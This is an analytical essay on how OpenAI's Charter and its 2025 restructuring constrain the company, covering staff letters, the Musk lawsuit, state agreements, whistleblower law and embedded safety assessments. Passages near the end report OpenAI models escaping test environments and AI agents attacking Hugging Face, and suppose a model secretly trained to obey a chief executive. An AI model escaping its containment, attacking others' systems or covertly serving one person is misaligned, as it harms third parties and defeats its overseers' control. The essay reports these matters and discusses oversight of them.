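The letter to the attorneys general relied on the Charter more than any earlier staff protest had. It quoted the Charter's mission, its duty to humanity, its promise to minimise conflicts of interest and the stop-and-assist clause. It did not quote the pledge to avoid unduly concentrating power, though that might have seemed relevant to a plan that would move control of AGI from a charity to investors. The omission makes sense because the attorneys general supervise charities. They could act if OpenAI abandoned its charitable purpose,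 without having to decide how much concentration of power was undue.

The signers also found a legal use for the Charter that did not depend on anyone having a contract. The attorneys general could enforce the purpose stated in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, which courts in Delaware and California interpret much like a contract. A Delaware court considers outside evidence if the text is ambiguous, and a California court can consider it if the words could reasonably have the proposed meaning. The signers thought the certificate was clear, but argued that if it wasn't, OpenAI's other statements would support their interpretation. The Charter could therefore help show that OpenAI's purpose was for AGI to go well, whoever built it.

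OpenAI defended the restructuring as necessary to compete for investment and staff. The signers replied that winning helps the mission only if humanity is better off with OpenAI in the lead. They doubted that it was, citing the exit agreements and reports of rushed safety testing. They also compared the plan to a nuclear safety charity selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good causes.

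They asked OpenAI whether the new company would recommit to stop-and-assist, and whether OpenAI believed that no other leading AI company was aligned with the mission. These questions gave officials parts of the Charter to investigate. An answer to the second would have been especially useful to staff. If OpenAI had named a rival it considered responsible, employees could have held it to that later, and if it had said there were none, it would have had to explain why.

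The letter also reminded OpenAI of Altman's 2018 comment on the Charter's account of what the company would refuse to do for money: "we made this public so the public would hold us accountable to that". An employee who cites the Charter publicly can reasonably argue that she is using it as Altman intended.

*Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* (Goldman, 2025) reports OpenAI's response that the nonprofit "will be strengthened" and that the public benefit corporation would resemble Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work". The letter's organisers pointed out that none of the former OpenAI employees who signed it worked at Anthropic.

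### Why OpenAI kept nonprofit control

On 5 May 2025, less than two weeks after the letter, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the business, which would still become a PBC. The company attributed its decision to hearing from civic leaders and to discussions with the offices of the two attorneys general, and did not credit its former employees.

The attorneys general probably mattered most. OpenAI needed their approval to restructure, and had to finish by the end of the year to secure all of a $40 billion funding round led by the investment company SoftBank. A long legal fight with either official could have cost it billions. Delaware's attorney general had already filed her own brief in Musk's case, so she didn't need former employees to alert her. Twelve days is also a short time to redesign a company of that size, which suggests the talks were well advanced when the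 letter appeared.

There is still some reason to think the former employees helped. Two weeks before their letter, a coalition of Californian nonprofits, foundations and labour groups had also asked the state's attorney general to intervene, but it focused on whether the nonprofit would receive a fair price. OpenAI could have met that objection by giving the nonprofit more shares. The former employees and their co-signers argued that no price could make up for losing control, and OpenAI conceded on control. The officials may have reached that view independently. But people who had worked under the Charter were well placed to explain why control mattered, and their evidence would have been hard to dismiss as activists misunderstanding the company.

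The former employees couldn't threaten to resign, as staff had when they brought Altman back in 2023. They relied instead on a text, some knowledge of how OpenAI had used it, and two attorneys general with the power to act. The announcement didn't meet all their demands, which included keeping the caps on investors' profits, and OpenAI went on to negotiate the final terms with the attorneys general until October.

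### Objections from serving staff

Employees who stayed at OpenAI had more to lose by objecting. In October 2025 Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, who had signed the letter to the attorneys general, revealed that OpenAI had subpoenaed him for private messages about the company. OpenAI said in its defence that Encode had taken Musk's side in the lawsuit, and that the company wanted to know who was funding its critics.

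Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, responded on X that what had happened did not seem good, and that he might be risking his career by commenting. He warned that OpenAI must not become a frightening power, and appealed to its duty to all of humanity.

Achiam's appeal closely followed the Charter's language, and it shows an advantage of broad wording. The power pledge covers only uses of AI, but the duty to humanity has no such limit, so a serving employee could apply it to a company's use of lawyers against small nonprofits. His position also helped, since it would have been awkward for OpenAI to punish the person responsible for its mission for taking that mission seriously. By July 2026 he no longer held that post but was still at the company, according to the blogger Zvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Nothing suggests that his comments caused the change.

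Staff had been milder about Sora, an app with a feed of AI-generated videos that OpenAI launched at the end of September 2025. John Hallman, a researcher, said he had felt some concern when he learned of the release, but he praised the team's work. Boaz Barak, who works on safety, said he was both worried and excited, and thought it too early for OpenAI to congratulate itself on avoiding the harms of other social media. Altman replied that the company needed money and that most of its research was still aimed at AGI.

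Hallman and Barak did not accuse OpenAI of breaching the Charter, and its text would have given them little support if they had. A video feed might waste people's time without harming humanity in the sense the drafters meant. Altman could also defend almost any profitable product as a way to pay for the mission. A commitment not to build products that maximise the time people spend on them would have been easier to apply, but the Charter does not contain one.

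### Campbell's testimony and the verdict

On 7 May 2026, Musk's lawyers called Rosie Campbell to testify before Gonzalez Rogers, who had turned away a brief from Campbell and other former employees a year earlier. Campbell had worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them. The Mendocino Voice reported that the team was particularly concerned about "concentrations of power", in which a few companies control a disproportionate share of AI capability.

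This is the clearest sign that anyone at OpenAI worked on the subject of the power pledge as part of their job. It also shows how staff might interpret "unduly concentrate". Campbell's team worried about companies, presumably including OpenAI, holding too much AI capability compared with everyone else. The engineer fears that one executive will gain too much power inside a company. The pledge could cover both, but employees who had spent years thinking about the first problem might not immediately recognise the second.

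At the end of 2024, OpenAI told Campbell that it was dissolving her team. The team's members could look for other jobs at the company, but she saw no way to continue the work she cared about, so she left. She testified that without such work it would be "difficult to achieve the mission". Her argument is reasonable, although the Charter does not require OpenAI to maintain any particular team. Employees could have objected more easily to the closure if the Charter had committed OpenAI to, for example, having someone independent of product managers review how its models affected the distribution of power.

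OpenAI's lawyers asked Campbell about the enormous computing power needed to develop AI. She agreed that commercial products required it, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Her opponents could quote the Charter in reply, because it commits OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities. Campbell could point out that the Charter presents this as a means to the mission, and that OpenAI would also consider the mission fulfilled if it helped others build safe AGI. But the lawyers' interpretation was plausible too, and a jury would have had to choose between the two.

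On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony and less than two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had brought his claims too late, so it did not decide whether OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit mission. *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (Daily Journal, 2026) reported that the nine jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form. Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding, according to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026). Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, said he planned to appeal. He may struggle, because appeal courts are reluctant to overturn findings of fact, and the date by which Musk should have sued is largely a factual question.

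William Savitt, who led OpenAI's defence, told reporters that the jury had found Musk's claims to be "stories, not facts", and that OpenAI was a "not-for-profit, mission-driven organization". The jury had decided only that Musk sued too late, so the verdict neither vindicated Campbell and the other former employees nor showed that OpenAI had kept to its mission.

The time limit on lawsuits can make any founding text hard to enforce in court. Musk had three years to bring his claim for breach of charitable trust. OpenAI argued that the period began long before he sued, since he had stopped donating in 2017 and the company had created its for-profit arm in 2019. Musk answered that the breach was not complete, or at least not apparent to him, until 2023, when a $10 billion investment by Microsoft led OpenAI to remove its profit caps. When a company departs from its purpose in small steps, a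 plaintiff may not have enough evidence of a breach until it is too late to sue. Employees could help by recording each step as it happens, but somebody with standing would still have to sue in time.

### Pacing the Frontier

The largest staff statement of the period did not mention the Charter. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published Pacing the Frontier, a short letter that had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signers warned that companies might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not yet ask for a slowdown.

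Neither the letter nor the 70 public comments that signers left cite a charter, mission statement or other founding text. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the comments and the list of names from the letter's website. The nearest comment is from Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who noted that his employer "has said that humans should remain in control of AI development" and that he agreed. OpenAI itself appealed to its founding purpose when it endorsed the letter, describing the subject as "at the core of our mission" in a statement that Zvi reproduced.

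The signers had good reasons to leave out the founding texts. Their letter had to suit employees of several companies, and a clause from OpenAI's Charter would mean little to someone at Meta. They also demanded something that no single company's text could provide. They wrote that every company was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down, and Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

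Gao's remark is hard to reconcile with the stop-and-assist clause, in which OpenAI promised to stop competing with a suitable rival and help it if that rival came close to AGI first. By July 2026 the leading companies thought they might be close to automating AI research, which made the clause more relevant than ever. Yet no one who commented asked whether OpenAI should prepare to help Anthropic, or Anthropic to help OpenAI. They may have thought that no rival met the conditions, but it seems more likely that most no longer expected OpenAI to act on the clause, and some may not have known about it.

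Signing carried much less risk than the earlier protests. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signers withheld their names. Zvi quotes an estimate that around 3% of OpenAI's staff had signed by the first evening, compared with about 94% who signed the letter to bring Altman back. Organisers seem to have concentrated on senior people, so the low figure doesn't mean everyone else disagreed.

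The wording helped to attract such a broad group. Fortune (2026) called it "notably careful and slightly vague". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about AI, complained that "address emerging risks" could mean either fixing today's security failures or preventing human extinction. Zvi agreed that the phrase was ambiguous, but thought the ambiguity was deliberate and right because it let people with different fears sign the same text. This may also partly explain why the power pledge is vague. But broad wording also makes it harder for people to agree later on whether someone has broken a pledge.

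Some signers valued the letter mainly for what it let them learn about one another. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Jeff Klingner, a Google engineer, thought coordination would become possible once people at all the labs, in China and America, saw that the others also wanted to slow down. (Google and OpenAI staff had given a similar reason for a letter on military AI earlier in 2026, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.) This is the coordination argument from Weingast's model, and a public list of signatures helps people coordinate better than a charter that employees read alone. But the list showed employees only that the signers were concerned about the speed of AI research, not how many of them would refuse an improper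 order from a chief executive.

A few comments raised the question of power. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines wrote that many proposals for a slowdown would "centralize control of AI into a few hands". Brandon Houghton of OpenAI warned that if rules applied only to public models, companies might move their most advanced capabilities into private systems "accessible only to a select few". Houghton's concern is almost the same as the engineer's, and he stated it more clearly than the Charter does. He asked for oversight that would also cover private models, and did not suggest that OpenAI had already promised anything on the subject.

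## What the 2025 restructuring made binding, and who can enforce it

In October 2025, OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware to keep publishing its Charter, renewing the Charter's pledge on concentrated power. That pledge bears on Houghton's July 2026 warning about companies moving their best models out of sight. How useful the agreement is to staff depends partly on the kind of company OpenAI became and partly on who can enforce it in court.

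### The duties of a public benefit corporation

Directors of a Delaware PBC must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and its stated public benefit. The statute does not assign weights to these. Directors meet this duty if they were informed, had no personal interest in the decision, and did not choose something that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. A board that discussed the mission for an afternoon and then took the more profitable course would nearly always meet this standard.

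The directors owe no duty to the public beneficiaries. Shareholders can sue over how the directors balance shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit, but only if together they own at least 2% of the shares. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%.

This threshold is very high for OpenAI at present. Not For Private Gain, the coalition that wrote to the attorneys general in spring 2025, valued the nonprofit's 26% stake at about $130 billion in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). At that valuation, the whole company is worth about $500 billion and a 2% stake about $10 billion. If OpenAI lists its shares, the threshold will fall to $2 million, which some long-serving employees could meet alone. They would be suing as shareholders, so they would need to own shares directly, not through a vehicle like the one that held employees'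 units in 2023.

The OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, can already meet the threshold to sue, and it has a duty to the mission. But nine of its 11 directors also sit on the PBC's board, so it would mostly be suing its own directors. Other shareholders also have some influence over those directors, because a two-thirds vote can remove up to a third of the PBC's board in any 12 months. That might worry a director who wanted to give up a lot of profit for the Charter.

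A company can also stop being a PBC. Delaware used to require a two-thirds vote for this, but since 2020 a board proposal and a simple majority of the voting shares have been enough. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, was a benefit corporation under a similar Nevada law. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had given up that status by May 2024 without announcing it. Someone who joined xAI because of its legal commitment to a public benefit could have worked there for more than a year without learning that the commitment had ended.

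OpenAI would find it harder to leave in this way, because of what it agreed with the two states.

### What OpenAI agreed with California and Delaware

On 27 October 2025, the day before the restructuring closed, OpenAI signed a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), who agreed not to object. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a Statement of No Objection after securing similar commitments. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) summarises them.

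| Subject | California's memorandum | Delaware's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | The PBC's mission will be identical to the nonprofit's | The same |
| Charter | The PBC will publish the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission" | The PBC will use the Charter's principles to carry out the mission |
| Safety and security | PBC directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' returns | The same |
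| Reports | The PBC will report publicly on its progress toward the mission at least once a year | No mention |
| Notice to the state | At least 21 days before the nonprofit consents to certain listed changes | "Advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance" |

In a later compliance review, Not For Private Gain (2026) matches the California clauses on reports and 21 days' notice to similar clauses in Delaware's full statement, so the last two differences are smaller than they look.

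California's version requires the PBC to publish the Charter, and mentions using its principles only when describing what the text contains. A company that left the Charter on its website and ignored it could claim to have met that duty. In Delaware's announcement, the PBC commits to using the principles. An announcement carries less legal weight than the statement it summarises, and Not For Private Gain reads both states' clauses as requiring the PBC to adopt the Charter's principles. Still, an employee writing to California would do well to quote the whole clause.

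The agreements' strongest commitment is on safety and security. It requires the PBC's directors to ignore profit on these issues instead of balancing it against the mission. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee also has an effective right to approve the company's actions on them, and it can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds.

OpenAI has not said publicly what it counts as a safety or security issue. A model that secretly favours the chief executive would surely qualify, and the engineer's case probably would too. An exclusive contract with a government's security service is more doubtful, since the company could treat it as an ordinary sale. Not For Private Gain asked whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, and the coalition had earlier regretted that the rule didn't clearly cover lobbying. Decisions like these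 may concentrate power without making any model less safe in the usual sense. If they fall outside the clause, directors can weigh that risk against revenue.

The restructuring also removed a protection that dealt more directly with power. OpenAI had reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology had excluded AGI. The Foundation now has no special right to govern AGI beyond its approval rights on safety and its power to appoint and remove directors.

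### Changing the mission and changing the Charter

The PBC's mission is now fairly hard to change. It is in Article III of the company's certificate, and the PBC needs the Foundation's written approval to amend that article. The Foundation must notify California's attorney general at least 21 days before it consents and supply all the material facts. The attorney general can hire experts to review the change at the Foundation's expense.

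These clauses do not name the OpenAI Charter, which OpenAI published in 2018. The notice clause refers twice to the "PBC Delaware charter", but that is a legal term for the certificate of incorporation.

Under the approval and notice clauses, OpenAI could delete the power pledge from its website without asking the Foundation or notifying either state's attorney general.

OpenAI might still have broken the agreement. The California memorandum requires the PBC to publish the Charter "as published at" a specified web address. If those words refer to the October 2025 text, OpenAI has to keep publishing that text, and deleting a pledge is a breach. If they refer to whatever the page contains at any given time, OpenAI can edit it as long as something called the OpenAI Charter remains there.

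The first reading seems better. An attorney general who bargains for a document presumably wants that document, and a lawyer in the Delaware office described the Charter as "one of the key concessions that we got". The concession would mean little if OpenAI could rewrite the Charter a week later. But OpenAI's lawyers could argue otherwise. The clause just before this one refers to the nonprofit's mission "as currently codified", and a court might ask why the drafters left out "currently" when they referred to the Charter. The drafters also listed six kinds of change that need the Foundation's approval and four that need notice, and they could have included changes to the Charter in either list but didn't.

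The Charter may have some indirect protection. The PBC needs the Foundation's approval to amend its Corporate Governance Guidelines, so if those guidelines incorporate the Charter, changing the Charter would be harder than it appears.

It is also uncertain what happens if OpenAI leaves the text unchanged but acts against it. Not For Private Gain argued that the stop-and-assist clause would legally bind the PBC only if it were in the certificate, which it isn't. An attorney general could still argue that OpenAI had represented that it would use the Charter's principles and was not doing so. That argument might succeed if OpenAI publicly renounced stop-and-assist. A case based on the power pledge would be much harder to win, because the state would have to prove that some concentration of power was undue.

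OpenAI has begun to refer to another text. Its public policy agenda of June 2026 described its work as "guided by five core principles", which it had issued in April (OpenAI, 2026). The memorandum does not stop the company from having additional principles. But if the two texts conflict, a manager can cite the newer one. An employee will then have to explain why the older one should prevail, and the memorandum gives her a good answer if she knows about it.

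California's memorandum does not mention the agreements, in use since 2019, in which employees accepted that the Charter came before profit. Those agreements governed interests in a limited liability company. The restructuring turned that company into a PBC, so OpenAI probably replaced the operating agreement that gave the mission priority, and that priority can hardly have survived in full. An acknowledgement of it in an employee's contract could still be in force. The memorandum excludes any "other understandings" on its subject only between the nonprofit and the attorney general, so it could not cancel a contract with an employee. Staff who joined before October 2025 would have to compare what they signed on joining with what they signed when their units became shares.

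### Where an employee could report a breach

California's memorandum is between the attorney general and the nonprofit, and the San Francisco Superior Court hears their disputes. The engineer is not a party, so she still depends on someone with more authority to enforce it.

The attorneys general have the most power to enforce the restructuring's terms, since they can now enforce both their agreements with OpenAI and the nonprofit's charitable purpose. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and the state's Department of Justice described OpenAI's as "all of humanity". That includes the engineer, though she has no say in whether the attorney general brings a case.

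Senior PBC executives must also be available to meet California's office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available twice a year. Officials could use an employee's tip to decide what to ask at these meetings. However, the Foundation has to pay for outside experts only when they review a change that requires notice, so if the engineer reported a breach of the Charter, the state would have to investigate at its own expense.

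An OpenAI employee would probably help California most by showing that the company had told the state something untrue. The state's Attorney General relied on information from OpenAI in agreeing not to object to the restructuring, on condition that the company had left out no material facts. If the employee has a document showing that OpenAI misdescribed its controls, officials can compare it with what the company told them.

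The Safety and Security Committee could act faster, because it can demand changes before a model is released. It is a committee of the Foundation, so its members owe their duty to the mission when they serve on it. But the agreements don't give staff a right to contact the committee or require the committee to reply.

Three former employees wrote to it anyway in October 2026. OpenAI had just fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety, saying they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". They denied this and told reporters that OpenAI had punished them for being outspoken (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an outside group investigating an incident in which OpenAI's models hacked another company. Balesni had been negotiating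 with other companies over a commitment to keep AI reasoning readable, and was told that he had talked too much to outside safety organisations, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, by Koch, Turner and the whistleblower advocate Amber Scorah (2026). Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email, which an IT error had left in her inbox, and had reported it within minutes.

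In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni argued that they had kept to the company's mission and to its working norms at the time. They did not cite the Charter, though its section on cooperation with other institutions would have supported their case. Their main complaint was that the norms had shifted without warning, leaving colleagues "guessing where the line is". They asked OpenAI to write down how staff may work with outside safety groups, guidance that a founding text could not have supplied. OpenAI never had to argue about the mission because it had relied on its rules about information, much as Google relied on conduct rules when it dismissed the Nimbus protesters.

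The facts of the dismissals are still in dispute, and a company does need to protect confidential material. But anyone thinking of reporting an executive will have noticed the dismissals. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman that month asking him to protect whistleblowers.

### Whether the law would protect her

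California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of a statute or regulation, but the Charter is neither. Employees can report a violation to a public agency or to someone at the company with authority to investigate.

SB 53, the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, goes a little further. It protects some employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. But as enacted, this protection covers only people whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of a listed kind, such as a model helping to make a biological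 weapon or escaping its developer's control. An executive could therefore gather a great deal of power without creating a catastrophic risk as the law defines it.

Someone who reports only a breach of the power pledge is therefore probably unprotected. The Right to Warn letter pointed out this gap in 2024.

The engineer may be able to get around this by describing the same facts differently. If she writes that the private copy "unduly concentrates power", she is reporting a breach of the Charter, which is a statement on OpenAI's website and not a law. But if OpenAI's published safety framework requires access controls on its strongest models, she could report that the copy bypasses them. SB 53 requires the largest developers to follow their frameworks, so she would then be reporting a violation of state law, and Section 1102.5 should cover her even if she doesn't work on safety. Federal trade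 secret law similarly gives immunity to people who disclose a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, provided they do so solely to report a suspected violation of law.

This works only if the framework covers what the executive did. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and European rules. According to Not For Private Gain, it is narrower than the company's older Preparedness Framework and largely concerns models released outside the company. The Preparedness Framework covers internal use, but OpenAI may not be legally required to follow it. The framework the state can enforce could therefore be weakest on copies of models kept inside the company, which are what the engineer is worried about.

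SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel for the safety staff it covers. The company must send monthly updates to the person who reported, and must share reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any whom the report accuses. An engineer outside the safety teams might persuade a colleague on one of them to use the channel. Neither law protects her if she goes to the press, and a retaliation case may take years to win.

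### Assessors inside the company

In September 2026, after the hacking incident, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. Evaluators with such access might notice an abuse of power or hear about one from staff. On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, on much narrower terms than Altman had promised.

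Only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees, according to Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). One is Apollo Research, which will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI approves in advance which staff they can speak to, and if anyone else approaches them, they have to involve the company before any substantive conversation. The engineer could hardly use Apollo to report the chief executive, because OpenAI would learn that she had approached Apollo before she could explain why.

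Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the findings, according to the terms reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). That right has some value because a report full of refusals would embarrass OpenAI. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the freedom to explain its limits as essential to the pilot.

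In response to the criticism, OpenAI said that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen them over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. This is a fair answer for a researcher who wants to know how a monitoring system works, but it doesn't help an employee who needs to speak without the company knowing.

Transluce's assessors have better access to the Safety and Security Committee than OpenAI's staff do. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that they can raise concerns with the committee directly and that the committee will receive their full, unredacted findings. OpenAI could give employees the same access without changing its agreements with the states.

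The assessments cover how models behave, and none of the published terms covers the conduct of executives. The assessments could still catch one kind of power grab, in which somebody trains a model to secretly obey the chief executive. Apollo will examine training data for anything that might encourage a model to work against its developers, and evidence of the secret training might be in that data. But Apollo could miss it, because a model that obeys the head of the company might not seem to be working against its developers.

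### The first year of oversight

The best evidence that the Safety and Security Committee uses its powers comes from its chair, Zico Kolter, who testified in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. He recalled "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay" to a model, and said that requests for more information had held up others. He added that nobody had pushed back. His testimony was under oath and fairly detailed, so the committee evidently does use its powers. But the public does not know which models it delayed or why. His examples also concerned releases, so they don't show whether the committee would learn of a private copy of a model, which nobody would submit for release.

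OpenAI's models had been finding ways out of their test environments since May 2026, and in July about 700 AI agents took part in an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible. The committee depends on what people tell it, and it is not publicly known whether anyone had told it about the earlier warning signs. OpenAI said afterwards that the committee would oversee its investigation. The company also slowed some training while it prepared new safeguards, and urged California's governor to strengthen SB 53 with independent audits and shutdown controls.

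In its September review of the year, Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation had any staff to help its part-time directors oversee the PBC. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, had testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about whether the nonprofit had safety researchers, so he may have meant only that it did not do such research itself. Not For Private Gain still considered his answer hard to reconcile with agreements that gave the nonprofit the final decision on safety. The Foundation also has a financial reason to favour speed, since it receives extra shares if the PBC's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years.

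The states had required the Foundation to appoint, within a year, a second director who, like Kolter, does not sit on the PBC's board. On 9 September 2026 it appointed Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher who had once worked at OpenAI. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published for the agreement's first anniversary, called this the bare minimum and suspected a public relations move after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI still kept its promise, and anyone could check that by counting the directors at the deadline. Staff can now also approach a second director whose only duty is to the mission.

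OpenAI's promise in the Charter to minimise conflicts of interest has been harder to apply. The *OpenAI Report Card* lists a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, signed about two months after the restructuring, when Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all held shares in Cerebras. It puts Altman's stakes in companies that deal with OpenAI at more than $2 billion. These holdings don't prove that any contract was bad. The memorandum requires conflict-of-interest policies and a majority of independent directors on the PBC's board, but it lets that board decide which relationships compromise a director's independence. To judge whether the Cerebras contract breached the Charter, an employee would need to know how the board handled the conflict, and OpenAI has not published the details of its policy.

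In their September review, the critics marked OpenAI as compliant on the Charter because the text was still on its website. They had no comparable way to check whether anyone at the company was using it.

The annual report could show that. The PBC must publish one "at least annually" to demonstrate progress toward its mission. None had appeared by September 2026, and none seems to have appeared since, although the restructuring's first anniversary passed in late October. OpenAI could argue that it has until the end of the calendar year, because the memorandum sets no date. The memorandum also doesn't require the report to mention the Charter. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to cover eight topics, which included how it would carry out the stop-and-assist clause but did not include the power pledge.

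## How OpenAI reworded its commitments, 2023 to 2026

The Charter that OpenAI has to keep publishing reads much as it did in 2018, but since 2023 the company has changed many of the commitments around it. A company can change a commitment by editing the text, publishing a newer text and citing that instead, giving the same words a new meaning, or removing the people whose job was to apply them. Employees can prove that a web page was edited with an archived copy, but they may have no such record when a chief executive starts using an old word differently.

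### Edits to the text

In autumn 2023 OpenAI replaced all the core values on its careers page. It had previously asked staff to be audacious, thoughtful, unpretentious, impact-driven, collaborative and growth-oriented. The five new values were "AGI focus", "Intense and scrappy", "Scale", "Make something people love" and "Team spirit". Semafor's *OpenAI quietly changed its core values* reported the change, citing an archived copy of the page from 25 September. The Independent's *ChatGPT creator quietly changes core values from ‘thoughtful’ to ‘scrappy’* reported that the company had made the switch by 16 October.

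Neither list would have helped the engineer much, because it would be hard to show that a private copy of a model violated a value such as thoughtfulness. Under "AGI focus" on the new page, OpenAI wrote that it was committed to building safe, beneficial AGI and that "anything that doesn't help with that is out of scope". A manager could use this to dismiss a question about who controls a model. An employee could reply that AGI under one person's control is not beneficial, but she would have to cite the Charter, because none of the five values concerns power.

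The next edit removed a much clearer rule, the ban on "military and warfare" uses. Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned activity with a high risk of physical harm and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The new version barred customers from harming themselves or others and kept weapons as an example, but dropped "military and warfare". OpenAI presented the rewrite as making the policy "clearer" and "more readable". The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) revealed the deletion two days later. Few people had noticed it before then, according to Palazzolo's *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You*.

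OpenAI spokesman Niko Felix told The Intercept that the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember, and that "Don't harm others" was broad but easy to grasp. He declined to say whether this principle ruled out all military use. He gave a different reason in a later email, saying OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The company told Army Technology that the old policy had not made clear whether such work was allowed.

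The second reason is more convincing. A ban on "military" uses might well have covered software that protects hospitals from hackers, if the Pentagon was paying for it. But OpenAI could have fixed that with an exception for defensive cybersecurity, and instead it removed the whole category. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, told The Intercept that the narrower wording left room for OpenAI to support military operations as long as it did not develop weapons. For example, the new wording arguably allows software that plans supply routes for an invasion, which the old ban plainly covered.

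When OpenAI signed a deal with the Pentagon in February 2026, an employee who objected could no longer cite a published rule against military work. The loss was limited, because the policy had applied only to customers and OpenAI had refused to tell The Intercept in 2023 whether it would enforce the old ban.

OpenAI also changed the mission statement in its tax returns. American charities must file a public return every year with a brief description of their mission or main activities. For 2022 and 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit wrote that its mission was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In the return for 2024, which became public in November 2025, the mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity".

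Alnoor Ebrahim, a Tufts University professor who studies how nonprofits answer to the public, noticed that "safely" had been dropped from OpenAI's mission statement (*In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*). The programmer Simon Willison separately compared the wording in OpenAI's tax returns (*The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, 2026). Gioino reviewed all nine returns (*OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, 2026). The texts she reproduces show six versions, and so five changes.

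By its tax return for 2020, OpenAI had dropped from its mission summary a sentence about openly sharing its plans. In the return for 2021, it replaced the aim of helping "the world build safe AI technology" with developing and deploying that technology itself. This moved the summary away from the Charter, in which OpenAI would also consider its mission fulfilled if it helped others to succeed. OpenAI added the word "safely" only in the return for 2022, but every earlier version had mentioned safe AI, so the return for 2024 was the first with no reference to safety.

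Gioino quotes OpenAI's explanation that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal". This is partly fair, because the new summary matches the mission in the 2018 Charter, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI also dropped the phrase about financial return. That phrase had supported the promise in the 2019 agreements to put the Charter before profit, and OpenAI removed it while preparing to lift the caps on investors' returns.

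OpenAI can reword its tax summary each year, but doing so doesn't amend the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, which contains the purpose that the attorneys general enforce. Critics have sometimes treated the summary as the company's legal purpose. It does have some legal weight, since the tax authority can use it to judge whether a charity still deserves its exemption, as Willison points out. An employee who tells colleagues that OpenAI has deleted safety from its mission can expect someone to reply that the Charter still promises safe AGI.

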